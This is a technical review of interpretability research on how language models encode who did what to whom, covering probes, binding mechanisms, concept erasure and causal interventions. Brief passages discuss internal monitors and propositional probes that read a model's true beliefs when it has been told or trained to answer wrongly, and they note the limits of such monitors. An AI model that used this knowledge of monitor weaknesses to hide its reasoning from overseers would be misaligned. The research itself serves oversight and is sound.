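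The first experiment, which used no probe, compared each of 94 active sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with four variants. For the models, similarity was the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' activations, taken from a special summary token in BERT and from the full stop in the other models. People rated the similarity of the same kinds of pairs on a sliding scale. In the table, 1 means most similar to the original.

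| Variant | Roles | Structure | Rank in all four models | Rank for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | same | same | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | same | different | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| The author saved the lawyer. | reversed | same | 1 | 3 (tied) |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | reversed | different | 4 | 3 (tied) |

People grouped the sentences by who saved whom. In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the original than the passive with the same meaning was. The sentence with near-synonyms was only the third closest, which suggests that shared words have a large effect on the activations.

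The result shows that roles have little influence on overall similarity, but the activations could still contain role information. Suppose the part of an activation that encodes the role accounts for 1% of its squared length, and reversing the roles only flips the sign of that part. The cosine between the two sentences would be 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, yet a linear probe could read the sign perfectly. If changing from active to passive flipped a part that accounted for 10%, the cosine would fall to 0.80. Denning and colleagues recognized this possibility and designed the second experiment to look for role information in any subset of the numbers in an activation.

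### Twelve constructions

The second experiment used 1,200 sentences about giving and similar events, divided into 50 sets. Each set has 12 constructions in two versions, with the giver and receiver swapped. For example, the man gives the woman the milk in one version, and the woman gives it to the man in the other. The constructions vary in voice, in whether the sentence is a cleft, and in whether the receiver follows "to". Denning and colleagues call the receiver the patient, but in most role schemes the receiver is the recipient and the milk is the patient, so the experiment is strictly about telling givers from receivers.

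The researchers trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, on pairs of sentences from the same set. Its input for each pair was one sentence's activation minus the other's, and it classified the roles as the same or reversed. Each training run used 9,000 pairs from ten constructions, and the test used 200 pairs from the other two.

The accuracies from activations, mostly below 60%, were often still significantly above chance. The highest came from layer 5 of GPT-2, with an average between 59 and 67% (a 95% confidence interval). For BERT, Denning and colleagues also trained classifiers on attention weights, giving them the weights of both sentences end to end. The best of its 144 attention heads did much better, and its accuracy hardly depended on how much the two constructions differed:

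| Differences in structure between the two sentences | GPT-2, layer 5 | BERT, best attention head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 80.1% |
| One | 65.8% | 79.4% |
| Two | 62.4% | 79.2% |
| Three | 54.2% | 78.4% |

The paper interprets this as a difference between activations and attention, but it may also come from measuring them at different places in the sentence. The attention weights connect the verb and the nouns, while the activations come from a single token that has to summarize the whole sentence. Probing BERT's activations at the nouns, with the same twelve constructions, would show which explanation is right.

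Denning and colleagues report that 70.3% of people rated a pair of sentences with the same roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles, when the sentences differed in one or two features. In 2024 the figure was 56.9%, from a smaller sample that covered only 12 of the 50 sets because of a coding error. Neither figure measures how well people understand the sentences. Someone who knew who gave the milk to whom might still rate the reversed sentences as very similar, because both are about a man, a woman and some milk. The attention head's 79% therefore does not mean that it identifies roles better than people do.

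The giver comes before the receiver in six of the twelve constructions and after in the other six, so order alone does not identify the giver. Combining order with voice works better. The rule "the first person is the giver, unless the sentence contains 'by'" is wrong for only one construction, "it was the woman who the man gave the milk to". A classifier that followed this rule would be right on 55 of the 66 pairs of held-out constructions, or 83%. Separate results for the 11 pairs that include the exception would best show whether the attention head does more than follow the rule.

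### Could the classifier have missed the roles?

The low scores from activations might come from the form of the test. The following analysis of the design does not come from Denning and colleagues.

Suppose a model encodes the giver along one direction r, adding +r to the activation when the man gives and −r when the woman does. Let A and B be two constructions, with the man as the giver in A₁ and B₁ and the woman as the giver in A₂ and B₂. The table leaves out the difference between the constructions.

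| Pair | Roles | Difference, if A always comes first | Difference, if the man's version comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ and B₁ | same | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ and B₂ | same | 0 | 0 |
| A₁ and B₂ | reversed | +2r | +2r |
| A₂ and B₁ | reversed | −2r | +2r |

If A always comes first, the reversed pairs are on both sides of the matching ones, so no single threshold can separate them. The classifier would get at most three in four pairs right, even though the model encodes the roles perfectly. In practice it would probably do worse. Weight on r hurts on one reversed pair at least as much as it helps on the other, so a support vector machine, which penalizes large weights, would tend to set that weight near zero and score about 50%.

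The 75% limit holds however the model encodes roles. A linear classifier adds one contribution from each sentence, so with A always first, its scores for the two matching pairs have the same total as its scores for the two reversed pairs. This is also true when the two sentences' vectors are concatenated. Putting the sentences in random order would also limit the expected accuracy to 75%.

Denning and colleagues do not specify the order of the sentences within a pair, but their results imply that it depended on who was the giver, at least in many of the tests. One test on GPT-2's layer 5 reached 99.5%, and the best attention head averaged 79%. A linear classifier could not realistically reach either figure if the order were random or depended only on the construction. The order would depend on the giver if, for example, the researchers listed all the sentences with the man as giver before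 those with the woman and paired them in that order. All the reversed differences would then be +2r, and one threshold would be enough.

The objection therefore probably does not explain the low scores. With a consistent order, the classifier should have been able to find a role code shared by all twelve constructions, if one existed. It could also have learned a different direction for each set of nouns, because the same 50 sets appeared in training and testing. The result is reasonable evidence that these activations, at the tokens tested, have no strong linear role code shared across the constructions. Training a probe on single sentences to predict whether the man or the woman is the giver would be simpler and would avoid the question of order.

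Role information may still be present in a form that varies between constructions. Accuracy for GPT-2's layer 5 ranged from 32% to 99.5%. Denning and colleagues interpret the low accuracies as a sign of overfitting, in which the classifier learned details specific to its training constructions. But 32% on 200 balanced pairs is too far below 50% to be random guessing. The classifier must have relied on a real difference between the sentences, possibly in how noun order is encoded, that predicted the wrong label in the new constructions.

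### Reading a failed probe

A low score shows that one kind of probe, with certain training examples, failed to predict the role from certain activations. Before concluding that the activations lack the role, a researcher has to rule out other explanations:

| Possible reason for failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The text up to that token does not determine the role | Work out the best score possible from that text alone |
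| The probe cannot express the rule | Add an artificial role code to the activations and see whether the probe finds it |
| The information is at another token or in the attention weights | Probe the verb, the nouns, the last token and the attention heads |
| There are too few examples | Plot accuracy against the amount of training data |
| The code differs between words or constructions | Compare accuracy on familiar and new ones |

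The artificial code is an easy way to detect problems like the one with pair order. If a researcher adds +r or −r to every activation depending on who the giver is, and the classifier still scores 50%, the fault is in the test. It also helps to train the same kind of probe on a property that the activations almost certainly contain, such as whether the sentence is active or passive.

Even when the checks find no evidence of the role, that result applies only to the kind of probe and the activations tested. The model might encode the role nonlinearly, or work it out only when a later word requires it. Researchers can also test the model's behaviour by asking it directly who did what, to find out whether it can tell at all.

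Dawlah and colleagues' results show how much a probe's score can depend on these details. At the last token, accuracy was nearly perfect for familiar pairs of people. When they trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 28.3%, well below chance. They attribute this to the probing set-up. The figure was the same for all three models, which supports their explanation, since three different models would be unlikely to reverse the roles equally often. Two pairs are also very few for learning a direction that works for everyone.

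At the target noun itself, the same test on new pairs gave 59 to 64% accuracy. In a left-to-right model, the probe usually has to guess when the target comes first, so even a perfect probe would score about 75%, classifying half of the nouns with certainty and guessing on the other half. The probes achieved about 38 to 58% of the possible improvement from 50% to that ceiling.

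## How the model ties a role to a word

A vector that encodes "the tiger punched the panther" has to do more than register a tiger, a panther, an agent and a patient. Suppose it simply added up one vector for each:

h = tiger + panther + agent + patient

The sum would be the same for "the panther punched the tiger", so no probe, however large, could recover who punched whom. The vector also has to encode which role goes with which word, and this requirement is called the binding problem.

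The problem is milder when each noun has its own activation. If the activation at "tiger" is tiger + agent and the one at "panther" is panther + patient, each role is stored with its noun. But labeling "tiger" as an agent is an easy task for a probe, because the researcher has already picked out the token. To answer "Who punched?", the model has to find the agent among several nouns and retrieve its identity at a later token.

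One part of the activations does resemble an unordered list of concepts. Dawlah and colleagues studied a "workspace" that earlier research had proposed for monitoring models. It is a set of directions, each of which, on average, makes the model more likely to output a particular word in its vocabulary. The researchers kept the 16 most active directions for each sentence and trained linear probes to predict whether a given person was the agent. The table gives accuracy at the last token for familiar pairs of people.

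| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Activation without the workspace part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part with as many dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

In the larger Gemma model, the most active directions included those for "noun" and "Passive", so the workspace held some information about grammar but little about who did what. A monitor that relied on the workspace could detect that a text involves a model, a user and deception, but probably not who plans to deceive whom.

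### Multiplying words by roles

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, solve the binding problem with multiplication. Each word that fills a role has a filler vector f, and each role has a vector r. The representation multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the products:

M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each product is a matrix that contains every number in f times every number in r. To recover the word in role j, multiply M by an unbinding vector u_j, chosen so that r_j·u_j = 1 and r_i·u_j = 0 for every other role i:

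M u_j = f₁(r₁·u_j) + f₂(r₂·u_j) + … = f_j

Unbinding vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

For a two-dimensional example, let tiger = (1, 0), panther = (0, 1), agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, 2). The unbinding vectors are then (2, −1) for the agent and (−1, 1) for the patient. The table lists each matrix row by row.

| Sentence | Plain sum | M | M × (2, −1), the agent | M × (−1, 1), the patient |
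|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. | (3, 4) | [1 1; 1 2] | (1, 0), tiger | (0, 1), panther |
| The panther punched the tiger. | (3, 4) | [1 2; 1 1] | (0, 1), panther | (1, 0), tiger |

Recovering the agent takes only a matrix multiplication, so a linear probe that has learned the filler vectors can identify the agent. Recognizing the role of an unfamiliar word is harder. The two matrices in the table differ by (tiger − panther)(agent − patient)ᵀ, and a linear probe trained on these animals learns to detect that difference. The corresponding difference for a lion and a bear may point in an unrelated direction, so the probe may not detect it.

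A product code could therefore explain why Dawlah and colleagues found that probes do well on familiar pairs of people and poorly on new ones. In their last-token test, however, a probe could not determine the label for a new pair even if the model encoded roles perfectly, because the label depends on which person the researchers chose as the target, and nothing in the last token's activation indicates that choice. The test at the target noun avoids this problem, but accuracy there was still modest.

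A probe may have to multiply numbers within the activation by one another to recognize a role regardless of which word fills it. Dawlah and colleagues tried a quadratic probe of this kind on the workspace, and it scored about the same as guessing (52.2% and 44.9% in two models). Running it on the full activation at the noun, with new pairs of people, would be a better test of whether the models use a product code.

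### Fitting products to real activations

Zhang and McCoy tested directly whether activations have this form, using their sentences of the type "the actor will see the chef". They fitted the equation

h ≈ W vec(M) + b

where vec(M) writes the matrix as one long vector. Training adjusts W, b, the filler vectors and the role vectors to bring the prediction as close as possible to the frozen model's activation.

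The fit explained 90 to 94% of the variance (R²) on test sentences for three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector for uses such as search. For three language models, Zhang and McCoy used the last layer's activation at the full stop. The fit explained 64% of the variance for OLMo 2 13B, 71% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that the fit was worse because these activations had not been trained to represent whole sentences.

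The fitted structure also provides probes without any training on labels. The weights of a probe for role j are

W_probe = F(u_jᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

Here W⁺ approximately reverses W, the middle factor unbinds role j, and F compares the result with the filler vector of every word. The table compares these constructed probes with ordinary trained probes for two of the embedding models. Random guessing among 77 occupations would give 1.3% accuracy.

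| Model | Role | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Object | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The subject and object probes share one set of filler vectors, so Zhang and McCoy suggest that "actor" has a common representation in both positions. The fit alone is limited evidence for this, because there are only 82 occupations and verbs, and each filler vector has 128 or 256 numbers, enough for W to give "actor as subject" and "actor as object" unrelated vectors. A good fit therefore shows mainly that the subject, verb and object each contribute separately to the activation.

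A better test withholds some combinations of noun and role. Zhang and McCoy refitted the embedding models on sentences that never used seven of the nouns as subjects or seven others as objects. Average R² was 0.95 on sentences with the missing combinations and 0.97 on other test sentences. If each combination had its own unrelated vector, the refitted models would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. However, 95% of the sentences with missing combinations contain only one, and the verb and the other noun are familiar, so R² could stay fairly high even if the prediction for the noun in its new role were poor. Measuring the error for that noun separately would show how well the models predict it.

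Behavioural evidence comes from small recurrent networks that Zhang and McCoy trained to copy or reverse six numbers. When a fitted vector replaced the network's encoding of the sequence, the output was still right 99.97% of the time on average. When some number-position combinations were left out of the fit, accuracy on sequences containing them averaged 94%, with a range of 82 to 100%.

Zhang and McCoy also changed activations inside the three language models. One of their prompts reads "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". Another has "actor" instead. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into the other, at one layer and one token, and measures how far the output moves towards the other answer. They compared ordinary patching with a version that calculates the new activation from the old one:

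h_linguist ≈ h_actor + W vec((linguist − actor) r_subjectᵀ)

The two methods had almost identical effects across layers and tokens. The correlations were 0.9998 for OLMo 2, 0.99991 for GPT-OSS and 0.99999 for Qwen3, and the average difference in effect was between 0.0005 and 0.0014. The average difference is more convincing, because high correlations are easier to reach when most patches have little effect, and here the effect was concentrated at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones.

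The calculated vector evidently contains enough information to switch the model's answer, subject to the general limits of patching. But the match would also occur if each word had an unrelated vector for each role, because it requires only that replacing one subject with another shifts the activation by a predictable amount.

Because every sentence in the fit is active, the "subject" vector could equally represent the agent or the first noun. To find out, one could fit a mix of active and passive sentences twice, once with subject and object as the roles and once with agent and patient. The better fit on held-out combinations would indicate which pair of roles the model uses.

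### Matching labels

A model can also bind words without multiplying anything if they have separate tokens. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied passages that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They propose that it adds a matching label, or binding ID, to the two words in each pair. For pair number k:

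activation at the name = f(name) + b_name(k)

activation at the country = f(country) + b_country(k)

When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They subtracted the first country's activations from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples, which cancelled out the countries and left mostly the difference between their labels. Adding this vector to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their labels. They did the same for names, and scored the answers against the original passage.

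| Change to the activations | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length, on both | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most informative. Making both swaps matched the labels again and brought back the right answers. If the swaps had merely damaged the activations, making both should have been worse than making one. The labels are also not simply positions, because exchanging the names' positional information hardly changed the answers.

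Labels estimated from one task partly worked in another. In a version with three people, the model was right 88% of the time with labels from the same task, 80% with labels from a task about fruit, and 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes. Without labels it scored 30%, about chance. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but they also found a question-answering task that involved a different mechanism.

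Binding IDs solve a problem that is easier than assigning semantic roles. A shared label is enough to connect Alice and France, because people live in countries and not the reverse. A shared label can also connect "tiger", "punched" and "panther", but it doesn't show which animal punched the other. A reversible sentence like this would need different labels for the agent and the patient, or some other way to mark the direction of the event.

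### From activations to whole statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding IDs to read complete statements from a model, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). A propositional probe works in three steps:

1. Linear probes scan every token for names, countries, foods and occupations.
2. A similarity score measures how strongly each of these words is bound to each name.
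3. The method pairs each country, food or occupation with the name that has the highest score.

The word's category supplies the predicate, so a country always produces a LivesIn statement. If z_s and z_t are the activations at two tokens, the similarity score is

d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

Here U contains 50 directions and S weights them. To find the directions, Feng and colleagues moved the labels of two pairs to their midpoint, which removes the difference between them. They then measured how the probability of the right answer changed when they varied a name's activation and a country's activation together.

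This is a low-rank bilinear score, derived from the model's answers instead of role labels. It is also symmetric, so d(s, t) always equals d(t, s), and it cannot distinguish "the tiger punched the panther" from "the panther punched the tiger". Feng and colleagues leave role binding to future work.

They built the probe for Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, using simple template sentences about two people. They tested it on new template passages, on short stories with the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also prompted the model about each fact. Each passage has six facts. "Overlap" is the number of statements that appear in both the output and the correct set, divided by the number that appear in either.

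| Passages | Probe, all six right | Model's answers, all six right | Probe, overlap | Model's answers, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
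| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The probe was less accurate than the model's answers in ordinary use, partly because its food detector did poorly on the Spanish text. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model seldom got all six facts right, and its overlap of about 0.5 means that about two of the six were wrong. The probe's readings barely changed. Feng and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model still represented the passage correctly, although it may have answered wrongly simply because it was following the instruction. The model trained to answer Spanish questions wrongly is closer to a case of a hidden fault. The probe recovered many of the facts from that model, but it got whole passages right too rarely to be a dependable monitor.

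Stereotypes affected both the probe and the model's answers. In one test, the passage identified a CEO as female only indirectly, through the country she lived in. The probe was less biased than the answers but still did worse when the facts went against a stereotype, which suggests that stereotypes influence the binding itself as well as the answer. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a more accurate method for the same task, with 95% accuracy on stereotypical passages and 94% on the others.

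Word order can also cause errors. Some passages introduced Alice and Bob, then gave the home country of "the latter" before that of "the former", so the countries appeared in the opposite order to the names. The probe got both countries right in 44% of these passages. Random pairing would give 25% and pairing by order 0%, so the score seems to reflect both meaning and order. In 78% of its errors, the probe assigned both countries to one person, and requiring a different person for each raised accuracy to 76%. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) likewise found a subspace that contributes to binding and mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear.

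### Retrieving the right participant

Order works well as a label in short passages, but less well in long ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of facts. In a shortened example, one prompt gives these facts and asks what Tim loves:

Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea.

Another prompt rearranges the facts and asks what Ann loves:

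Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea.

The researchers copied the last token's activation from the Ann prompt into the Tim prompt, just before the layers where the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the activation uses to identify the fact:

| Mechanism | What the copied activation points to | Answer in the Tim prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second fact in the list | jam |
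| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |
| None of these | No change | tea |

With 20 facts, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the models relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and many of the remaining answers came from facts close to the indicated position. A model of the process combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the language models' predicted probabilities.

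These results are a reason to be cautious about role tests with one event and two participants. A model can do well on short active sentences by retrieving the first noun, and even a test that balances active and passive sentences does not show whether retrieval would still work among twenty events. Longer passages with many reversible events, some active and some passive, would test both whether the model relies on noun order and whether it can retrieve roles among many events.

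The reflexive mechanism also affects where to probe. In "Tim loves tea", a left-to-right model cannot record at "Tim" what Tim loves, so to answer "Who loves tea?" it needs a pointer back to Tim, formed at a later token. Similarly, the link between "tiger" and its role in the punching is more likely to be at "punched", "panther" or the full stop than at "tiger".

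## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe at the right token may read a participant's role almost perfectly even if the model's later layers don't use that information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it with a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about both the city's streets and the type of ink at the factory that printed it, but someone navigating by the map uses only the information about streets. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A probe tests only the first of these conditions.

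### Information a task never required

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed networks for a property that was useless for the task the networks had learned. They trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

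They then trained a probe to predict tense from each network's sentence vectors. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless in the network's training and 82.9% when it had been useful. Guessing would give 50%. The verbs in the probe's test set did not occur in its training set, so the probe could not have succeeded by memorizing them.

Most of the tense information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on ordinary text. When the networks started from random embeddings, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Even so, a network can encode information that its task doesn't require. In an artificial task where the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe still identified the strings containing "c" with accuracy well above chance, though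 less accurately when the network was small.

These results show that a probe can score highly on information the network doesn't use at all, but not that this is common. Unlike these networks, language models can do their task better by tracking roles. For example, knowing who threw the punch helps predict the next words after "The tiger punched the panther, so the panther". But it is still unclear whether a model uses the particular encoding that a probe has found.

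### One pair of animals, three interventions

To find out, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Suppose a model reads

The tiger punched the panther. The animal that threw the punch was the

and let m be the log probability of "tiger" as the next word minus that of "panther". If the model understands the sentence, m should be higher here than after "The panther punched the tiger." Comparing the two sentences matters because a model may simply prefer one animal's name.

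| Intervention | What changes | Evidence that the model uses the role | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Remove the direction that separates agents from patients | m becomes about the same for both sentences | Erase as many random directions |
| Subspace swap | Replace the role part of the activation with that from a sentence with reversed roles | The model names the other animal | Swap a random subspace of the same size |
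| Neuron ablation | Set the neurons most active for agents to zero | m becomes more similar for the two sentences | Zero as many random neurons in the same layers |

In each case the model should otherwise behave normally. If it can no longer complete "The two animals were a tiger and a", the intervention has damaged more than the role. In a left-to-right model, the change has to come at "punched" or later.

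Erasing a random direction is a necessary but weak control. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts for about 1/4,096 of the squared length on average, so erasing it changes almost nothing. Erasing nearly any direction along which activations vary a lot could have a larger effect. A stricter control would erase a direction that matters about as much for another property, such as tense.

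### Erasing a direction

The simplest erasure uses the weights of a trained probe. If w is the direction that a two-role probe reads, then, as Barez and colleagues write it,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The result has no component along w, so that probe now gives every noun the same score. A new probe may still find the role, though. Let r be +1 for agents and −1 for patients, let n be unrelated information, and suppose the activation is

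h = (r + n, n)

The probe direction w = (1, −1) recovers r exactly, because subtracting the second number cancels n. Projecting out w leaves (r/2 + n, r/2 + n), which still contains r.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeatedly trained a new probe and projected out its directions until no linear probe did better than choosing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The words were visible in the input, so accuracy was 94% before they removed any directions.

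Phrase boundaries are a clear example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. A probe identified the first word of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT might still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across six properties, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure, although six are too few to rule one out.

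Repeated projection can badly damage the representation. In the example above, a second round would remove the direction (1, 1), leaving (0, 0) and destroying n along with r. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) cites work by Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showing, in theory and in experiments, that the method harms useful information unrelated to the target.

Their own method avoids most of this damage. They prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. Erasure then only has to make the means equal, and their formula does so with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For two roles, it simplifies to

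h̃ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the mean activation of agents minus that of patients, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. The fraction measures how agent-like the activation is, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. Applied to h = (r + n, n), with agents and patients equally common, it gives (n, n), which removes the role and keeps everything else.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. Word accuracy was 94.1% before any change, and the table gives the accuracy after each one.

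| Property erased | Repeated projection | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Erasing grammatical relations by repeated projection seems to lower BERT's performance by 85 points, but removing random directions lowers it even more. This is unsurprising, since the method removed 779 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. LEACE removed 41 directions, and performance fell by 7 points. BERT's output layer seems to use grammatical relations, but far less than repeated projection suggests.

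As another check, Elazar and colleagues recommend supplying the erased label as an extra input and retraining the part of the model after the erasure. For grammatical relations, this brought word accuracy back to only 73.8%, so the projections must have removed other information too. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the same check after LEACE, accuracy reached 96.6%.

Erasing a role from one layer might have little effect if later layers can recompute it from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased a property from every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to activations already changed by the earlier ones. Doing this for part of speech in LLaMA 7B raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24. Both results suggest that the model relies on part of speech,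 but they give very different estimates of how much.

### What role erasure can remove or miss

Even a precise method removes whatever the labels pick out, and in ordinary text agent labels also pick out subjects. Suppose that the model adds a vector a to the activations of agents and subtracts it for patients, and does the same with a vector s for subjects and other nouns. If a share p of the clauses are active and the rest passive, the difference between the mean activations of agents and patients is

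δ = 2a + 2(2p − 1)s

When nine in ten clauses are active, δ = 2a + 1.6s, so the erased direction is largely a subject direction. Erasing it might then stop the model from naming the tiger because it removes information about which noun is the subject. With equal numbers of active and passive clauses, the s term cancels. Animacy and word order need the same balancing.

Erasure can also miss information that the model later uses. Suppose an activation contains the two numbers from the earlier example, one for whether a noun comes first and one for whether the clause is active, each +1 or −1. The role is their product. In balanced data, agents and patients both have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and a later layer can still multiply the numbers to get the role. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a two-valued label, LEACE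 removes at most one direction.

For these reasons, a lack of effect is weak evidence that a model does not use roles. Barez and colleagues add that a model may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy leaves its behaviour unchanged.

### Swapping part of an activation

Swapping asks more of a role code than erasure does. Instead of merely getting worse, the model should give a specific different answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method for finding the part to swap, called distributed alignment search. The researcher runs the model on a base sentence and a source sentence, then changes the base activation to

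h′ = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part of the activation the method replaces. The rest of the activation stays as it was in the base sentence.

The researcher also writes a simple algorithm that the model might be following, such as "find the agent, then name it". Training adjusts U so that the model's answers after a swap match those the algorithm would give if its variable had changed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. Because the method can use any directions, it can find a variable spread across many neurons, which swapping individual neurons would miss.

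Even a perfect score may not show what the subspace stores. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to compare sentences that differed in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved in every swap as if it stored whether one word implies the other. Closer analysis showed that it stored the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. But in a small network that compared pairs of objects, the subspace did store whether the objects were equal.

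The same ambiguity would arise with roles, and using different animals in the source sentence would help resolve it. Suppose the base sentence is "The tiger punched the panther" and the source is "It was the lion that the bear punched". The researcher swaps the subspace at the full stop and asks the model which animal threw the punch.

| Answer after the swap | What the subspace probably holds |
|---|---|
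| Panther | Which noun is the agent, the first or the second |
| Bear | The identity of the agent |
| Tiger | Nothing that the model uses for this answer |

Both sentences are active, so a difference in voice cannot explain a change in the answer. Intervening on a random subspace should leave the answer as "tiger". The method searches for a subspace that works, so it also needs testing on animals and verbs not used in the search.

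### Swaps that create their own effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a subspace swap can change the answer even if the model does not normally use the subspace. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 when the tiger is the agent and −1 when the panther is, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second number, and a high value would make the model answer "tiger", but it is always 0. The model must therefore be getting the roles from elsewhere.

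Now swap along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, with the tiger sentence as the source and the panther sentence as the base:

| | Activation | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| Source, tiger is the agent | (1, 0) | 1/√2 |
| Base, panther is the agent | (−1, 0) | −1/√2 |
| Base after the swap | (0, 1) | 1/√2 |

The second number is now 1, so the model switches to "tiger". The swap changed the second number, which affects the output but otherwise never varies, by using the first, which varies with the role but has no effect. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. They found one in GPT-2 Small, on sentences about one person giving something to another. A direction inside an MLP seemed to encode the order of the names, even though that MLP contributed almost nothing to the answer.

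Replacing the whole activation is a useful check. In this example, doing so gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged, which would be odd if part of the activation held a role that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the risk is lower for the activations passed between layers, which most role probes read, than for those inside an MLP. They found one direction in the activations between layers that did encode the order of the names, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it.

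The example could also mean that the direction v and the one perpendicular to it both carry the role and affect the answer, with effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such pairs. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their subspaces. The two sides agree on the algebra, so a role study can report both the partial and the full swap.

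The method becomes much less informative if the map from activations to variables can be nonlinear. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines the search to allow any learnable map that has an inverse, the simplest being a rotation. According to Barez and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that a complex enough map can make almost any network appear to follow a chosen algorithm, even a network with random weights.

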